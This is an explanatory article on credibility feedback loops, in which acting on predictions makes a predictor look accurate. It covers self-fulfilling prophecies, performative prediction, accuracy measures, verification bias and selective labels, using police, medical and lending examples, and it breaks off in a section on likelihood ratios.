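# Credibility feedback loops: how acting on predictions can make a predictor look accurate

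## Predictions that people act on

In a credibility feedback loop, people act on predictions, their actions help the predictions come true, and the apparent successes lead them to trust the predictor more and act on its predictions more often. Owen King and Mayli Mertens (2023) named this process in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*. It can arise when doctors use a prognosis to choose a treatment, when a bank uses a credit score to set an interest rate, or when police use a crime forecast to plan patrols. The concept rests on an older and more general observation that a prediction can change the thing it is about.

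Doctors may stop treating a patient in a coma because a test predicts that the patient will die. If the patient then dies, the prediction was correct, but the death reveals very little about the test's accuracy. The patient may have been beyond recovery, or the test may have been wrong and the end of treatment may have caused the death. The hospital's records look the same either way. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing what continued treatment would have done, which nobody can observe once treatment has stopped. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the same pattern for computer models that estimate a patient's risk of death.

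People's reactions to an eclipse forecast cannot change when the eclipse happens, so if it arrives on time, that is some evidence that the forecasting method works. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) made this point in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with Halley's comet, whose orbit is not affected by predictions of its return. Twenty years earlier, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had made a similar distinction between natural and social events. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy.

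A prediction can influence its outcome if someone's response to it can affect that outcome. Merton thought the effect was "peculiar to human affairs", but it can also occur with biological and physical events. For example, a doctor's decision can bring on a patient's death in hospital. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, counts climate forecasts among the predictions that shape their own subject, since they influence policies that affect later weather. Whether a response can affect the outcome depends on how people use the prediction as well as on what it is about. If the coma test's result stays in a sealed envelope until the patient has recovered or died, it cannot affect the outcome.

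### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for "a false definition of the situation" that evokes new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". He illustrated it with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound and can pay out much of its money quickly. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank fails, though it would have survived for many years without the rumour.

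In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) describes the bank run as a chain in which one depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws, which leads a second to believe the same and withdraw, which helps persuade a third. Together the withdrawals make the bank insolvent. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand this sequence, a condition that Merton left implicit. The depositors think the bank was insolvent from the start and that their fear was a response to it. Their mistake is understandable, since banks do sometimes fail because they were already insolvent, and the two kinds of failure look alike from outside. British drivers, by contrast, keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, and they know that this is the reason, so Biggs does not count the convention as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

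Merton wrote that whoever started the rumour will cite "the actual course of events as proof" of having been right, and that the result is a "reign of error".

Merton's main concern was racial discrimination, and one of his cases also shows how an observer might catch the error. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions because they believed Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left thousands of Black workers without work after the First World War, and employers facing strikes offered them jobs, so the unionists could point to plenty of strikebreaking. Merton's evidence that exclusion had caused it was that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where the unions later admitted Black workers. A longer record of strikebreaking under exclusion could not have shown this, because the unions had to change their policy before anyone could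 see its effect.

Merton's requirement that the belief start out false is hard to apply. In the coma case, nobody knows whether the prediction was false at first. Biggs therefore uses the phrase "false or arbitrary", meaning that a different belief would have created a different reality. King and Mertens drop the requirement and call a prediction self-fulfilling if its outcome comes about because of how people acted on it. By their definition, if ending treatment kills the patient, the prognosis was self-fulfilling, even if the illness would have killed the patient a week later.

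Acting on a prediction can also make it fail. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" and set it aside in a footnote; it is now usually called a self-defeating prediction. For example, when a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a side road, drivers can switch to it and cause a traffic jam. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) attributes the difference between the traffic jam and the bank run to what people do when they expect others to act. Drivers want to avoid other drivers, so a shared expectation tends to undo itself, whereas depositors want to withdraw if others are withdrawing, so a shared expectation confirms itself. Testing a theory by its predictions therefore becomes unreliable, because people's reactions can make a false prediction pass or a correct one fail.

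Many self-defeating predictions are deliberate. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of hospital models that predict which discharged patients will soon return. A high score prompts follow-up care meant to prevent the return. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes more generally that models for monitoring intensive-care patients, or for spotting customers about to leave, are meant to trigger an action that will make their predictions wrong. Such a model's output is best read as the risk that would exist if nobody used the model. If a ward acted on every warning and prevented every return, none of the warnings would come true, and it would be a mistake to scrap the model for that reason.

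### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers took up the subject late. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues called predictions "performative" if they influence the outcome they aim to predict. The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that perform an action rather than describe one, such as "I apologize." Performative prediction covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions, as well as cases where people change their own data in response to a model, as when loan applicants adjust their payment habits to get a better score.

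The standard recipe in machine learning is to choose the model that makes the smallest average error on data from some fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. Write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people are using it. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a case z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

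When people act on a model's predictions, the model affects its measured error both through the predictions it makes and through the data used to check them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a model can predict well in two ways. It can learn, which means fitting the world as it stands, or steer, which means moving the world towards a state that the model fits better. For example, a video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip, and therefore displays it prominently, makes a click more likely. A low error rate alone does not show whether it came from learning or steering.

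A related idea is performative stability. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use has produced. Anyone who collects new data and looks for an improvement will find none, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. Another model, if used instead, might still do far better on the data that its own use would have produced.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, also gave a mathematical answer to Morgenstern's pessimism. They asked whether a published forecast could still come true when people react to it. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line where outcome equals forecast, so at least one forecast satisfies R(p) = p. Suppose that 20 per cent of a bank's depositors will withdraw regardless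 of any announcement, and that every ten points in the announced figure add five points to the real one. Then R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, and an announcement of 40 per cent comes exactly true. Yet only 20 per cent would have withdrawn if the announcement had been zero, so a perfect match between forecast and outcome does not show that the forecast had no effect on the outcome.

As of 2026 the field is still mostly theory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), found that researchers have concentrated on proving when training procedures converge, and that few have run real-world experiments. Most experiments take an ordinary dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond to the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had measured the response directly, by putting a series of different models into use and recording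 the data that each one produced. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and in some settings unethical. Borrowers may take years to change their finances, and each model put into use reveals only its own effects. Cases like the coma test, where a prediction changes the outcome but not the facts that went into the prediction, are easier to study. A couple of studies of such cases have used real data, though the datasets are not public. The survey ends by criticizing the shortage of standard benchmarks and realistic data. The mathematics is good evidence that these effects are possible and shows what form they take, but not how large they are in a given hospital or bank.

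### Judging a predictor by its record

Describing how acting on predictions distorts a predictor's record requires the ordinary measures of accuracy. Suppose a hospital tests 100 patients and keeps the results from the doctors, so that nobody acts on them.

| Test result | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to die | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Predicted to survive | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

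The **base rate** is how often the outcome occurs when nobody acts on a prediction, here 24 in 100. The **hit rate** is the share of positive predictions that come true, here 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. (Medical papers call this the positive predictive value. In psychology, "hit rate" often means the share of actual cases that the test caught, here 16 of 24 deaths.) A hit rate means little without the base rate. If doctors had picked 20 patients at random, they could have expected about five to die.

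**Discrimination** is how well a predictor ranks cases. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. Pairing each of the 24 patients in the table who died with each of the 76 who survived gives 1,824 pairs. In 1,152 of them the test gave the worse prognosis to the patient who died, and in 640 it gave both the same one. The AUC is therefore (1,152 + 640/2) / 1,824, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

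A test with a good AUC can still have a poor hit rate. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* raises this limitation for rare surgical complications. If the hospital had ten times as many survivors and the test wrongly picked out the same fraction of them, the AUC would stay at 0.81, but the hit rate would fall to 16 of 56, or 29 per cent.

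**Calibration** is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated predictor gives a 30 per cent risk, the outcome occurs 30 per cent of the time. In the table, 16 of the 20 patients in the first group and 8 of the 80 in the second died, so the test is perfectly calibrated if it gives patients in the first group a risk of 80 per cent and those in the second 10 per cent. If it gave them risks of 40 and 5 per cent instead, it would rank the patients just as well but be badly calibrated.

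Calibration means less when predictions affect outcomes. Perdomo proved that a predictor can always achieve it, however people respond, but that even perfectly calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation between cases. For example, if a forecaster gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of some outcome, and hearing that figure makes each person's chance 50 per cent, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish one person from another.

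The usual way to judge a predictor is to compare its predictions with what happened, using measures like these. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, recommends checking a model's discrimination, calibration and practical usefulness, and checking the first two again on independent data before the model goes into clinical use. This is sound advice because it helps catch a common fault, which is that a model has fitted the quirks of the data used to build it. But it assumes that the predictions didn't affect the outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that standard machine learning is founded on the same assumption, since it treats the source of the data as something no model can affect. The assumption is true for eclipses, but when predictions determine what people do to the case in front of them, Kim and Perdomo (2022) write in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that accuracy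 "can be a paradoxical notion".

The assumption held in the table only because the doctors never saw the test results. Suppose they had seen the results and stopped treatment for all 20 patients predicted to die, and that the four who would have survived with treatment died as well. The hit rate would rise from 80 to 100 per cent and the AUC from 0.81 to 0.86, with no change to the test. Calibration would look worse, because the test gave those patients an 80 per cent risk and all of them died. The obvious fix would be to raise the stated risk to 100 per cent. Independent data would not reveal the problem if they came from a second hospital where the doctors also stopped treatment whenever the test predicted death.

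## What a credibility feedback loop is

King and Mertens describe a self-fulfilling prediction in four steps. A decision-maker treats a prediction as credible and acts on it. The action affects something that can respond to it, and the predicted outcome occurs as a result. The loop begins when the decision-maker takes this success as a reason to trust the next prediction.

Their main example of the four steps is the Oak School experiment, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. All the children at an elementary school took an intelligence test, but their teachers thought it could predict intellectual "blooming". The researchers chose about 20 per cent of the children at random and told the teachers that these children's scores pointed to remarkable gains over the next eight months. When the children took the test again eight months later, the chosen ones had gained significantly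 more than the others. Because the choice was random, the predictions contained no information about the children. The proposed explanation is that the teachers treated the chosen children differently, for example in the work they set and the feedback they gave.

King and Mertens cite a later review by Lee Jussim and Kent Harber, who warned against overstating the size of such effects. The experiment is also evidence for only part of the loop, because it tested whether the teachers' expectations raised the children's scores but not whether the teachers trusted the test more afterwards.

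### Why people act on a prediction

A prediction's credentials are whatever leads a decision-maker to treat it as fit to act on. King and Mertens list seven: persuasion, deference, reputation, wishful thinking, herd instinct, availability and process design. A police captain might use a crime forecast because someone presented it persuasively, because her position requires her to defer to the forecasters, or because they have an impressive reputation. She might like the forecast, or see other captains using it. She might need a forecast and have only this one. Or the department may have designed its planning process around the forecast, so that using it requires no decision.

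Few of these reasons have much to do with accuracy. King and Mertens think it is naive to assume that credentials must be based on evidence. People want predictions most when they are very uncertain, and then they often ask whether to use the prediction they have rather than whether it is true.

King and Mertens also interpret acting broadly. It includes moving officers to a new area, publishing a forecast, and feeding a forecast into another calculation. A teacher acts on a prediction that a pupil will do well merely by coming to expect it. The action can also be automatic, as when a computer predicts that a shopper will like a product and displays an advertisement for it.

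The action can then fulfil the prediction by changing either the thing predicted or the way people measure it. Suppose a teacher hears that a pupil will succeed and sets her harder exercises, so the pupil learns more and gets a high mark. King and Mertens call this substantive sensitivity, because the pupil's work has improved. Another teacher might teach as before but mark the pupil's essays more generously. King and Mertens call this interpretive sensitivity, because only the mark has changed. The wording of the prediction matters because generous marking can fulfil a prediction that a pupil will "succeed", but can hardly fulfil a prediction that she will answer 40 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly.

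### Three police captains

King and Mertens illustrate the problem with an invented city whose police have just hired data scientists to forecast crime. Each day the police captains receive a list of hotspots, areas where the data scientists expect a lot of crime. All the captains believe the forecasts but use them differently.

Captain Deployment sends extra patrols to the hotspots. Captain Rotation wants to share difficult work fairly, so she changes which officers patrol the hotspots without changing how many. Captain Avoidance wants to reduce her officers' stress and sends them away from the hotspots. Then a software update introduces a bug that makes the forecasts essentially random. Nobody notices, and the captains use the forecasts for a month.

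Suppose ten offences take place in every area each night. Residents report one of them, and each patrol records two more. Every area normally has one patrol, and Captain Deployment takes her extra patrols from a reserve.

| Captain | Patrols in a hotspot | Crimes recorded in a hotspot | Crimes recorded elsewhere | Error signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 2 | 5 | 3 | None, or a weak one |
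| Rotation | 1 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Avoidance | 0 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

Captain Rotation finds no more crime in the hotspots than anywhere else. This mismatch is an error signal that may lead her to complain to the data scientists or stop using the forecasts. Captain Avoidance gets an even stronger signal, since her hotspots look like the safest areas in the precinct. But Captain Deployment's records match the forecasts, so she has no reason to suspect the bug. Some of her hotspots will have quiet nights, because extra officers don't always lead to extra reports, but overall she sees more crime where the software predicted it.

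Only Captain Rotation's records are a fair test of the software. If the data scientists fixed the bug and the forecasts became excellent, she would start to see more crime in the hotspots. Captain Avoidance might still see less, because she would still have no officers there to record it. Captain Avoidance can tell from her error signal that something is wrong, but she would have to work out whether the problem is the forecasts or how she uses them.

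King and Mertens accept that Captain Deployment perhaps should have known better, since more officers will obviously record more crime. They are concerned with more complicated cases, where nobody understands the system well enough to see how acting on a prediction affects the outcome. Comparing predictions with outcomes may then be the best check available, and self-fulfilling predictions will pass it. Machine learning makes such cases more common because it can find patterns that predict well without revealing why.

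### Looking back at the record

After a month of apparent success, Captain Deployment trusts the forecasts more. King and Mertens say she has made a **retrospective process mistake**. A process mistake is treating something as independent of one's own activity when that activity influences it. Captain Deployment first made this mistake when she treated the crime rate as something to predict and forgot that her patrols would affect it. She makes the retrospective mistake when she treats the resulting records as independent grounds for trusting the next forecasts.

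People can make the retrospective mistake without having made the earlier one. In the coma case, the doctors know that ending treatment will lead to death. But if they never see the test proved wrong, they may become more comfortable with it. King and Mertens argue that the doctors should treat the lack of observed errors as no evidence either way, since no patient survives to contradict the test.

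The retrospective mistake completes the loop because the hits strengthen the predictor's credentials, so the decision-maker relies on the predictions more, which produces more hits. King and Mertens find it "natural" that Captain Deployment's confidence would grow, but this psychological assumption can fail. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' own behaviour made an AI's predictions more accurate over five rounds, yet the participants did not come to think the AI more accurate.

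A run of hits can strengthen any of the seven credentials, because the action produces the hits regardless of what first made the prediction seem credible. If Captain Deployment chose the software for its reputation, the hits will improve that reputation. If she was following other captains, those captains will seem to have been right. If she sent extra patrols to an area because she was prejudiced against its residents, the extra arrests will seem to confirm the prejudice.

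De Bruin (2025), in *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice*, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. In the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father, Herbert Greenleaf, assumes that a woman in her position cannot give a reliable account, and the police dismiss her too. Their continued disbelief makes her frustrated and less coherent, and Greenleaf can then point to her behaviour as proof that he was right. Fricker calls this a "terrible justificatory loop". She thinks Greenleaf's original judgement remains unjustified, because he had no good evidence for it at the time, but that from his point of view it is not irrational to see Marge's later behaviour as confirmation. Someone who doesn't realize how much they have influenced the evidence can reasonably draw a false conclusion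 from it.

### Credibility loops and outcome loops

So far, only Captain Deployment's trust in the forecasts has changed. Now suppose the data scientists add her crime records to the software's training data. The records will show more crime in the areas where she sent extra patrols, so the software will predict more crime there in future. King and Mertens call this an outcome feedback loop. It changes the predictions, whereas a credibility feedback loop changes how much people trust and use them.

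Each loop can occur without the other. Doctors could rely more and more on a printed checklist that nobody has revised in 20 years, which would be a credibility loop with no change in the predictions. A fully automatic system could retrain itself every night on the results of its own decisions, which would be an outcome loop that doesn't involve anyone's trust. The two loops therefore need different remedies. Keeping Captain Deployment's records out of the software's data would stop the outcome loop, but she would still see the forecasts come true and trust them more.

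An outcome loop can also make an irrelevant characteristic useful for prediction. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) study computer tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In an earlier draft (2023), they imagine that courts are especially likely to imprison defendants with blue hair. There is evidence that prison can make people more likely to reoffend, since it disrupts family ties and makes it harder to find work. Defendants with blue hair would then reoffend more often, and a developer who built a risk tool from court records would find that hair colour predicted reoffending. The pattern would be real, but the courts would have created it. Among defendants given the same sentence, hair colour would make no difference.

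### Hard cases

**The outcome would have happened anyway.** King and Mertens's definition still applies if the coma patient would soon have died even with treatment. They call such a prediction "operative", and call it "transformative" if the patient would otherwise have survived. BMJ's *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021) defends the same view with the example of a boxer: an opponent's blow still kills him even if his heart would have failed shortly afterwards. King and Mertens exclude cases where the response made no contribution at all. For instance, if a teacher is ready to mark a pupil generously but the pupil's work is excellent by any standard, the generosity doesn't affect the mark.

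If all of a predictor's hits were operative, it would have been just as accurate had nobody acted, and a high opinion of it would be correct. If they were all transformative, none of its positive predictions would have come true without the action. The decision-maker sees the same record in both cases, so a high opinion based on that record alone could be correct only by luck.

King and Mertens say that if a whole group accepts a "prediction" only because acting on it will make it come true, it has become a step towards bringing about the outcome rather than a prediction. They conclude that a group cannot deliberately carry out a genuine self-fulfilling prediction if all its members understand what they are doing. A single person can do so if the others don't know what is happening. For example, the Oak School researchers misled the teachers, and a devious captain could order heavy patrols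 to make a forecast look good.

In the coma case, by contrast, everyone involved knows that ending treatment will lead to death, but the doctors did not make the prognosis to bring the death about. They meant it as a judgement about the patient's condition and what the available treatments could achieve, and that judgement could have been wrong. Knowing that an action will decide the outcome is not enough to prevent a credibility loop, because the doctors would also have to remember this when they later review the test's record.

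Under King and Mertens's definition, a credibility feedback loop can occur even when the predictor is good. If Captain Deployment's software had no bug and could find the areas with the most crime, she would still see more recorded crime in the hotspots and trust the forecasts more. Her trust would be deserved, but she would be wrong to base it on the comparison between hotspots and other areas, since she would have seen a difference with random forecasts too.

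A credibility feedback loop can have a welcome result. The definition covers encouragement that helps a pupil succeed as well as a harmful prognosis. In another example, from the draft version of *Making a Murderer*, a low risk score might keep a defendant out of prison and so spare him the experiences that would have led him to reoffend. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, note that people usually want predictions of low risk to be self-fulfilling and predictions of high risk to be self-defeating.

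The result at Oak School suggests that more children might benefit from the attention the named children received, including the 80 per cent whom the researchers did not name. If the teachers had never learned that the names were chosen at random, they might have wrongly concluded that the test was good at spotting talent and should determine which children get the most attention.

**A market comes to follow a formula.** An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price in the future. The Black-Scholes formula calculates what an option should cost. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued in 2003 that the formula changed how traders behaved and so "made itself true".

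*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarizes a distinction MacKenzie later drew. A model has generic performativity if people use it, and effective performativity if using it changes their behaviour. It has "Barnesian" performativity if using it makes the world more like the model. The paper argues that machine learning systems in use have at least effective performativity. Effective performativity is not enough for a credibility loop, because the change in behaviour could instead make the predictions fail.

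Black-Scholes is an example of Barnesian performativity, but whether it also produced a credibility loop depends on how traders interpreted the match between the formula and prices. A trader would have made a retrospective process mistake if they thought the match showed that the formula had been right all along, but not if they used the formula because other traders did and understood that this was why it worked. King and Mertens leave out finance because the discipline already accounts for such effects.

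### Does a prediction that comes true deserve trust?

One objection is that people make practical predictions in order to plan, so a prediction that reliably comes true in use deserves trust, whatever makes it come true. A bank setting money aside for bad loans needs to know how many borrowers will default on the terms it actually offers, not how many would have defaulted on other terms. Likewise, if Captain Deployment wants to know where her officers will have the most paperwork tomorrow, the forecasts are a good guide.

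Some researchers have turned this view into a method, which the philosopher Donal Khosrowi calls endogenizing. The forecaster works out how people would respond to each possible forecast, then issues one that will come true given their response. The announcement that 40 per cent of depositors would withdraw their money was an example. Perdomo's proof that accurate prediction is always possible, however people respond, suggests that forecasters could use the method widely.

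Zezulka and Genin argue that acting on predictions can have terrible results. They use a well-known case from Pittsburgh, where researchers found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records would predict a low risk of death for patients with asthma. If doctors then began sending low-risk patients home, more of the asthma patients would die, and the model's predictions would become inaccurate.

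A forecaster who wanted only to be accurate would look for a number that came true. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of these patients die if they go home and 4 per cent die in intensive care. Suppose also that the share whom doctors send to intensive care rises steadily with the forecast, from none of them at a forecast of 0 to all of them at a forecast of 20 per cent. For a forecast p between 0 and 0.2, the death rate is

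R(p) = 0.2 − 0.8p.

The only forecast that comes true is about 11 per cent. Given that forecast, doctors send about 56 per cent of patients to intensive care, and 11 per cent of all patients die. If the forecast were 20 per cent, doctors would send every patient to intensive care, and only 4 per cent would die. The forecast would look badly wrong, but seven fewer patients in every hundred would die.

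Self-fulfilling predictions can look accurate without this kind of adjustment. Zezulka and Genin's other example is a public employment service that predicts who will stay out of work for a long time. If its caseworkers regard high-risk people as hopeless and give the training places to others, the high-risk people will tend to stay unemployed. The predictions will remain accurate, but "for the wrong reason". In earlier work with Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to benefit from it the most. Their high risk was partly a result of past decisions. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about medical models, which can keep ranking patients well after doctors start using them and still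 do harm.

A record of correct predictions is evidence about the predictor and the policy together. Captain Deployment can trust that if she sends extra patrols to the areas on the list, those areas will have more recorded crime. But she would have got the same result by choosing the areas at random, so her accuracy came from the patrols, which in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms is steering rather than learning.

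The objection is therefore right only when the decision-maker will keep responding in exactly the same way and just wants to know what will happen, as with the bank setting money aside. But decision-makers usually also use a record to decide whether to buy the software for another city, whether a rival product would be better, or whether the response is doing any good. For all of these they need to know what would happen if they acted differently, and they can't learn that from the record of hits.

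### Judging models that change what they predict

Philosophers disagree about what standard to use instead. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) summarizes two approaches described by Khosrowi. "Mitigation" means building the effects of predictions into the model so that it stays accurate. "Appraisal" means judging the model partly by its effects, so a pandemic forecast gets credit if it frightens people into staying at home and fewer of them die. Appraisal avoids penalizing a forecast for saving lives, but it makes choosing a model partly a moral decision, such as how to weigh public health against individual freedom. Mitigation may involve moral judgements too, since someone has to decide that accuracy matters more than the consequences.

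Some critics go further and hold that influencing the world is "never a legitimate purpose for a model". *Performative Paternalism*, a 2025 preprint, quotes this view and argues against it. The critics worry that scientists who use predictions to manipulate people are exceeding their role and threatening democratic decision-making.

Zezulka and Genin also warn that, in practice, people may notice an attempt to steer them and lose the trust it depends on. They imagine modellers who want more unemployed women in Graz to get training. Caseworkers there reserve places for people at moderate risk, so the modellers label more women as moderate. At first this works. Then the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted, suspect that they are too low, and start reserving places for people with low scores, who are more often men.

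Their own proposal is to predict what would happen under each available action. In the invented example, an asthma patient would get two figures, a 20 per cent risk of death at home and a 4 per cent risk in intensive care. The doctor could use them without mistaking the effect of past treatment for a fact about the patient, and people who disagreed about how to share out hospital beds could still accept the same figures. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want something similar for courts. In their 2023 draft, they proposed that risk scores leave out any risk that the sentence itself creates. In the published version, they instead ask for scores that include this risk but identify it separately. This seems better, because a judge who is considering prison needs to know if prison would make the defendant more dangerous. The data for both proposals is hard to get, because the records of a hospital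 that always ends treatment after a poor prognosis cannot show what would have happened if treatment had continued.

Credibility feedback loops also raise the question of who should answer for the outcome. Asked to justify the extra arrests in Captain Deployment's hotspots, the data scientists could reply that they had only made forecasts, and the captain could reply that she had only acted on what she expected to happen. King and Mertens think that both answers would be sincere, and that common business advice makes the problem worse. They quote a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommended separating the statisticians and programmers from the managers who use their results. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that everyone who develops, deploys or regulates such systems shares responsibility. They complain that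 researchers on algorithmic fairness have written a lot about bias and discrimination but very little about predictions that change their own outcomes.

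## What a hit rate is evidence of

A hit is evidence of a predictor's skill only if a skilled predictor would have been more likely to get it than an unskilled one. Skill here means picking cases where the outcome would have been unusually common even if nobody had acted. Captain Deployment's hits were poor evidence of skill because her extra patrols would have produced many of them in any area. Anyone who knows how often the response produces a hit by itself can calculate how weak the evidence is.

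### Three ways that acting produces hits

How people respond to a prediction can change the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) gives the example of Zillow, a property website whose price estimates affect what houses sell for. A high estimate can lead a buyer to offer more, and the sale price then seems to confirm the estimate.

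Acting on a prediction can also change what people record. Suppose a hospital's software predicts which patients will develop a fever, and nurses take those patients' temperature every hour instead of twice a day. The nurses will record more brief fevers among these patients, even if such fevers are just as common in the rest of the ward.

Finally, the response to a prediction can determine which cases anyone checks. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, describes this problem in the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). A biopsy shows whether a man has prostate cancer. Doctors recommend one only if his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer.

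The house price is an example of what King and Mertens call substantive sensitivity, and the fevers are an example of interpretive sensitivity. The PSA test is different because a high result only makes a biopsy more likely, without changing the patient's disease or what a biopsy would find.

### Cases that nobody checks

Medical researchers call the PSA problem verification bias. Machine learning researchers use the term "selective labels" for a similar problem with decisions. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer finds out how well a candidate works only by hiring them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds bail. A defendant held in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether a prediction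 that he would miss it was right.

Suppose a screening test has the same results as the hospital test in the earlier table. Of 100 people, 20 test positive, and 16 of them have the disease. Of the 80 who test negative, 8 have it. If doctors gave everyone a biopsy, they would find that the test was positive for 16 of the 24 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 67 per cent, and negative for 72 of the 76 without it, a specificity of 95 per cent. If they gave a biopsy only to those who tested positive, they would find 16 people with the disease and 4 without it. Because all 20 had tested positive, the sensitivity would seem to be 100 per cent and the specificity zero. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, reports errors in the same two directions when researchers leave out people whose disease status nobody checked.

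The hit rate is 16 of 20 either way. But the doctors who checked only the positives don't know that the disease rate among the others was 10 per cent, so they can't tell whether 80 per cent is any better than chance.

Counting the unchecked people as healthy makes the results more misleading. Suppose 20 per cent of a population has a disease and a useless test flags people at random. If doctors check everyone it flags and one in ten of the rest, they will record 20 cases per hundred people in the flagged group and 2 per hundred among everyone else. The flagged group would seem to have ten times the risk of the others.

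Verification bias has affected the evidence for real tests. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examines three studies of whether police officers can tell that someone has taken drugs. In two of them, only people who failed the officers' evaluation got a toxicology test. One of these two studies also tested blood for mescaline only when the officers had predicted mescaline, so the laboratory could not find it in anyone else. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites several older reviews of medical research. One found that 26 per cent of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 had verification bias that the researchers had not recognized, and another found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

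Statisticians can sometimes correct for the missing cases. The best-known method, by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, uses the people with negative results who had a biopsy to estimate how many of the others have the disease. The PSA paper found such methods inadequate when there are few false negatives, because the estimate then depends on a handful of people.

With selective labels, some kinds of people may have no recorded outcomes to estimate from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If every loan officer rejects a certain kind of applicant, reweighting the data cannot show whether those applicants would have repaid. They propose using the experts' agreement as a guide to the missing outcomes. This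 is reasonable if the experts reached their opinions separately, but if they agree because they all follow the same predictor, the method fills in the missing outcomes with that predictor's predictions.

The decision-maker often also knows something that the data leave out, such as how a defendant behaved in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) handles this by deriving a range for an algorithm's performance instead of a single figure. A single figure would require assuming that the recorded facts account for any link between a defendant's release and likely behaviour, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

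### How many hits a useless tool can get

Let b be the base rate, and let e be the chance that acting produces a recorded outcome where there would have been none. A flagged case can become a hit in two ways. The outcome would have occurred anyway, which has probability b, or it would not have occurred, which has probability 1 − b, and the response produces it. The expected hit rate of a tool with no skill is therefore

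h = b + (1 − b)e.

The formula assumes that acting never prevents an outcome. It applies whether acting changes the outcome or only the record. It also covers selective checking if record keepers count unchecked cases as negative.

In this invented example, a tool flags 100 areas at random. On a normal night the police would record a crime in 20 per cent of areas, so b = 0.20. They send extra patrols to the flagged areas, and the patrols record a crime in 30 per cent of those that would otherwise have had none recorded, so e = 0.30. The police should expect 20 hits that would have occurred anyway and 0.30 × 80 = 24 that the patrols produce, or 44 in all. They will record crimes in about 20 of every 100 unflagged areas. The flagged areas will therefore appear to have more than twice the usual risk, although the tool chose them at random.

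### Two readings of the same 44 hits

The **likelihood ratio** measures how strongly the 44 hits support the claim that the tool has skill. It is the probability of this record if the tool has skill divided by its probability if the tool has none. An observer who initially considers skill and no skill equally likely should end up with odds in favor of skill equal to this ratio.

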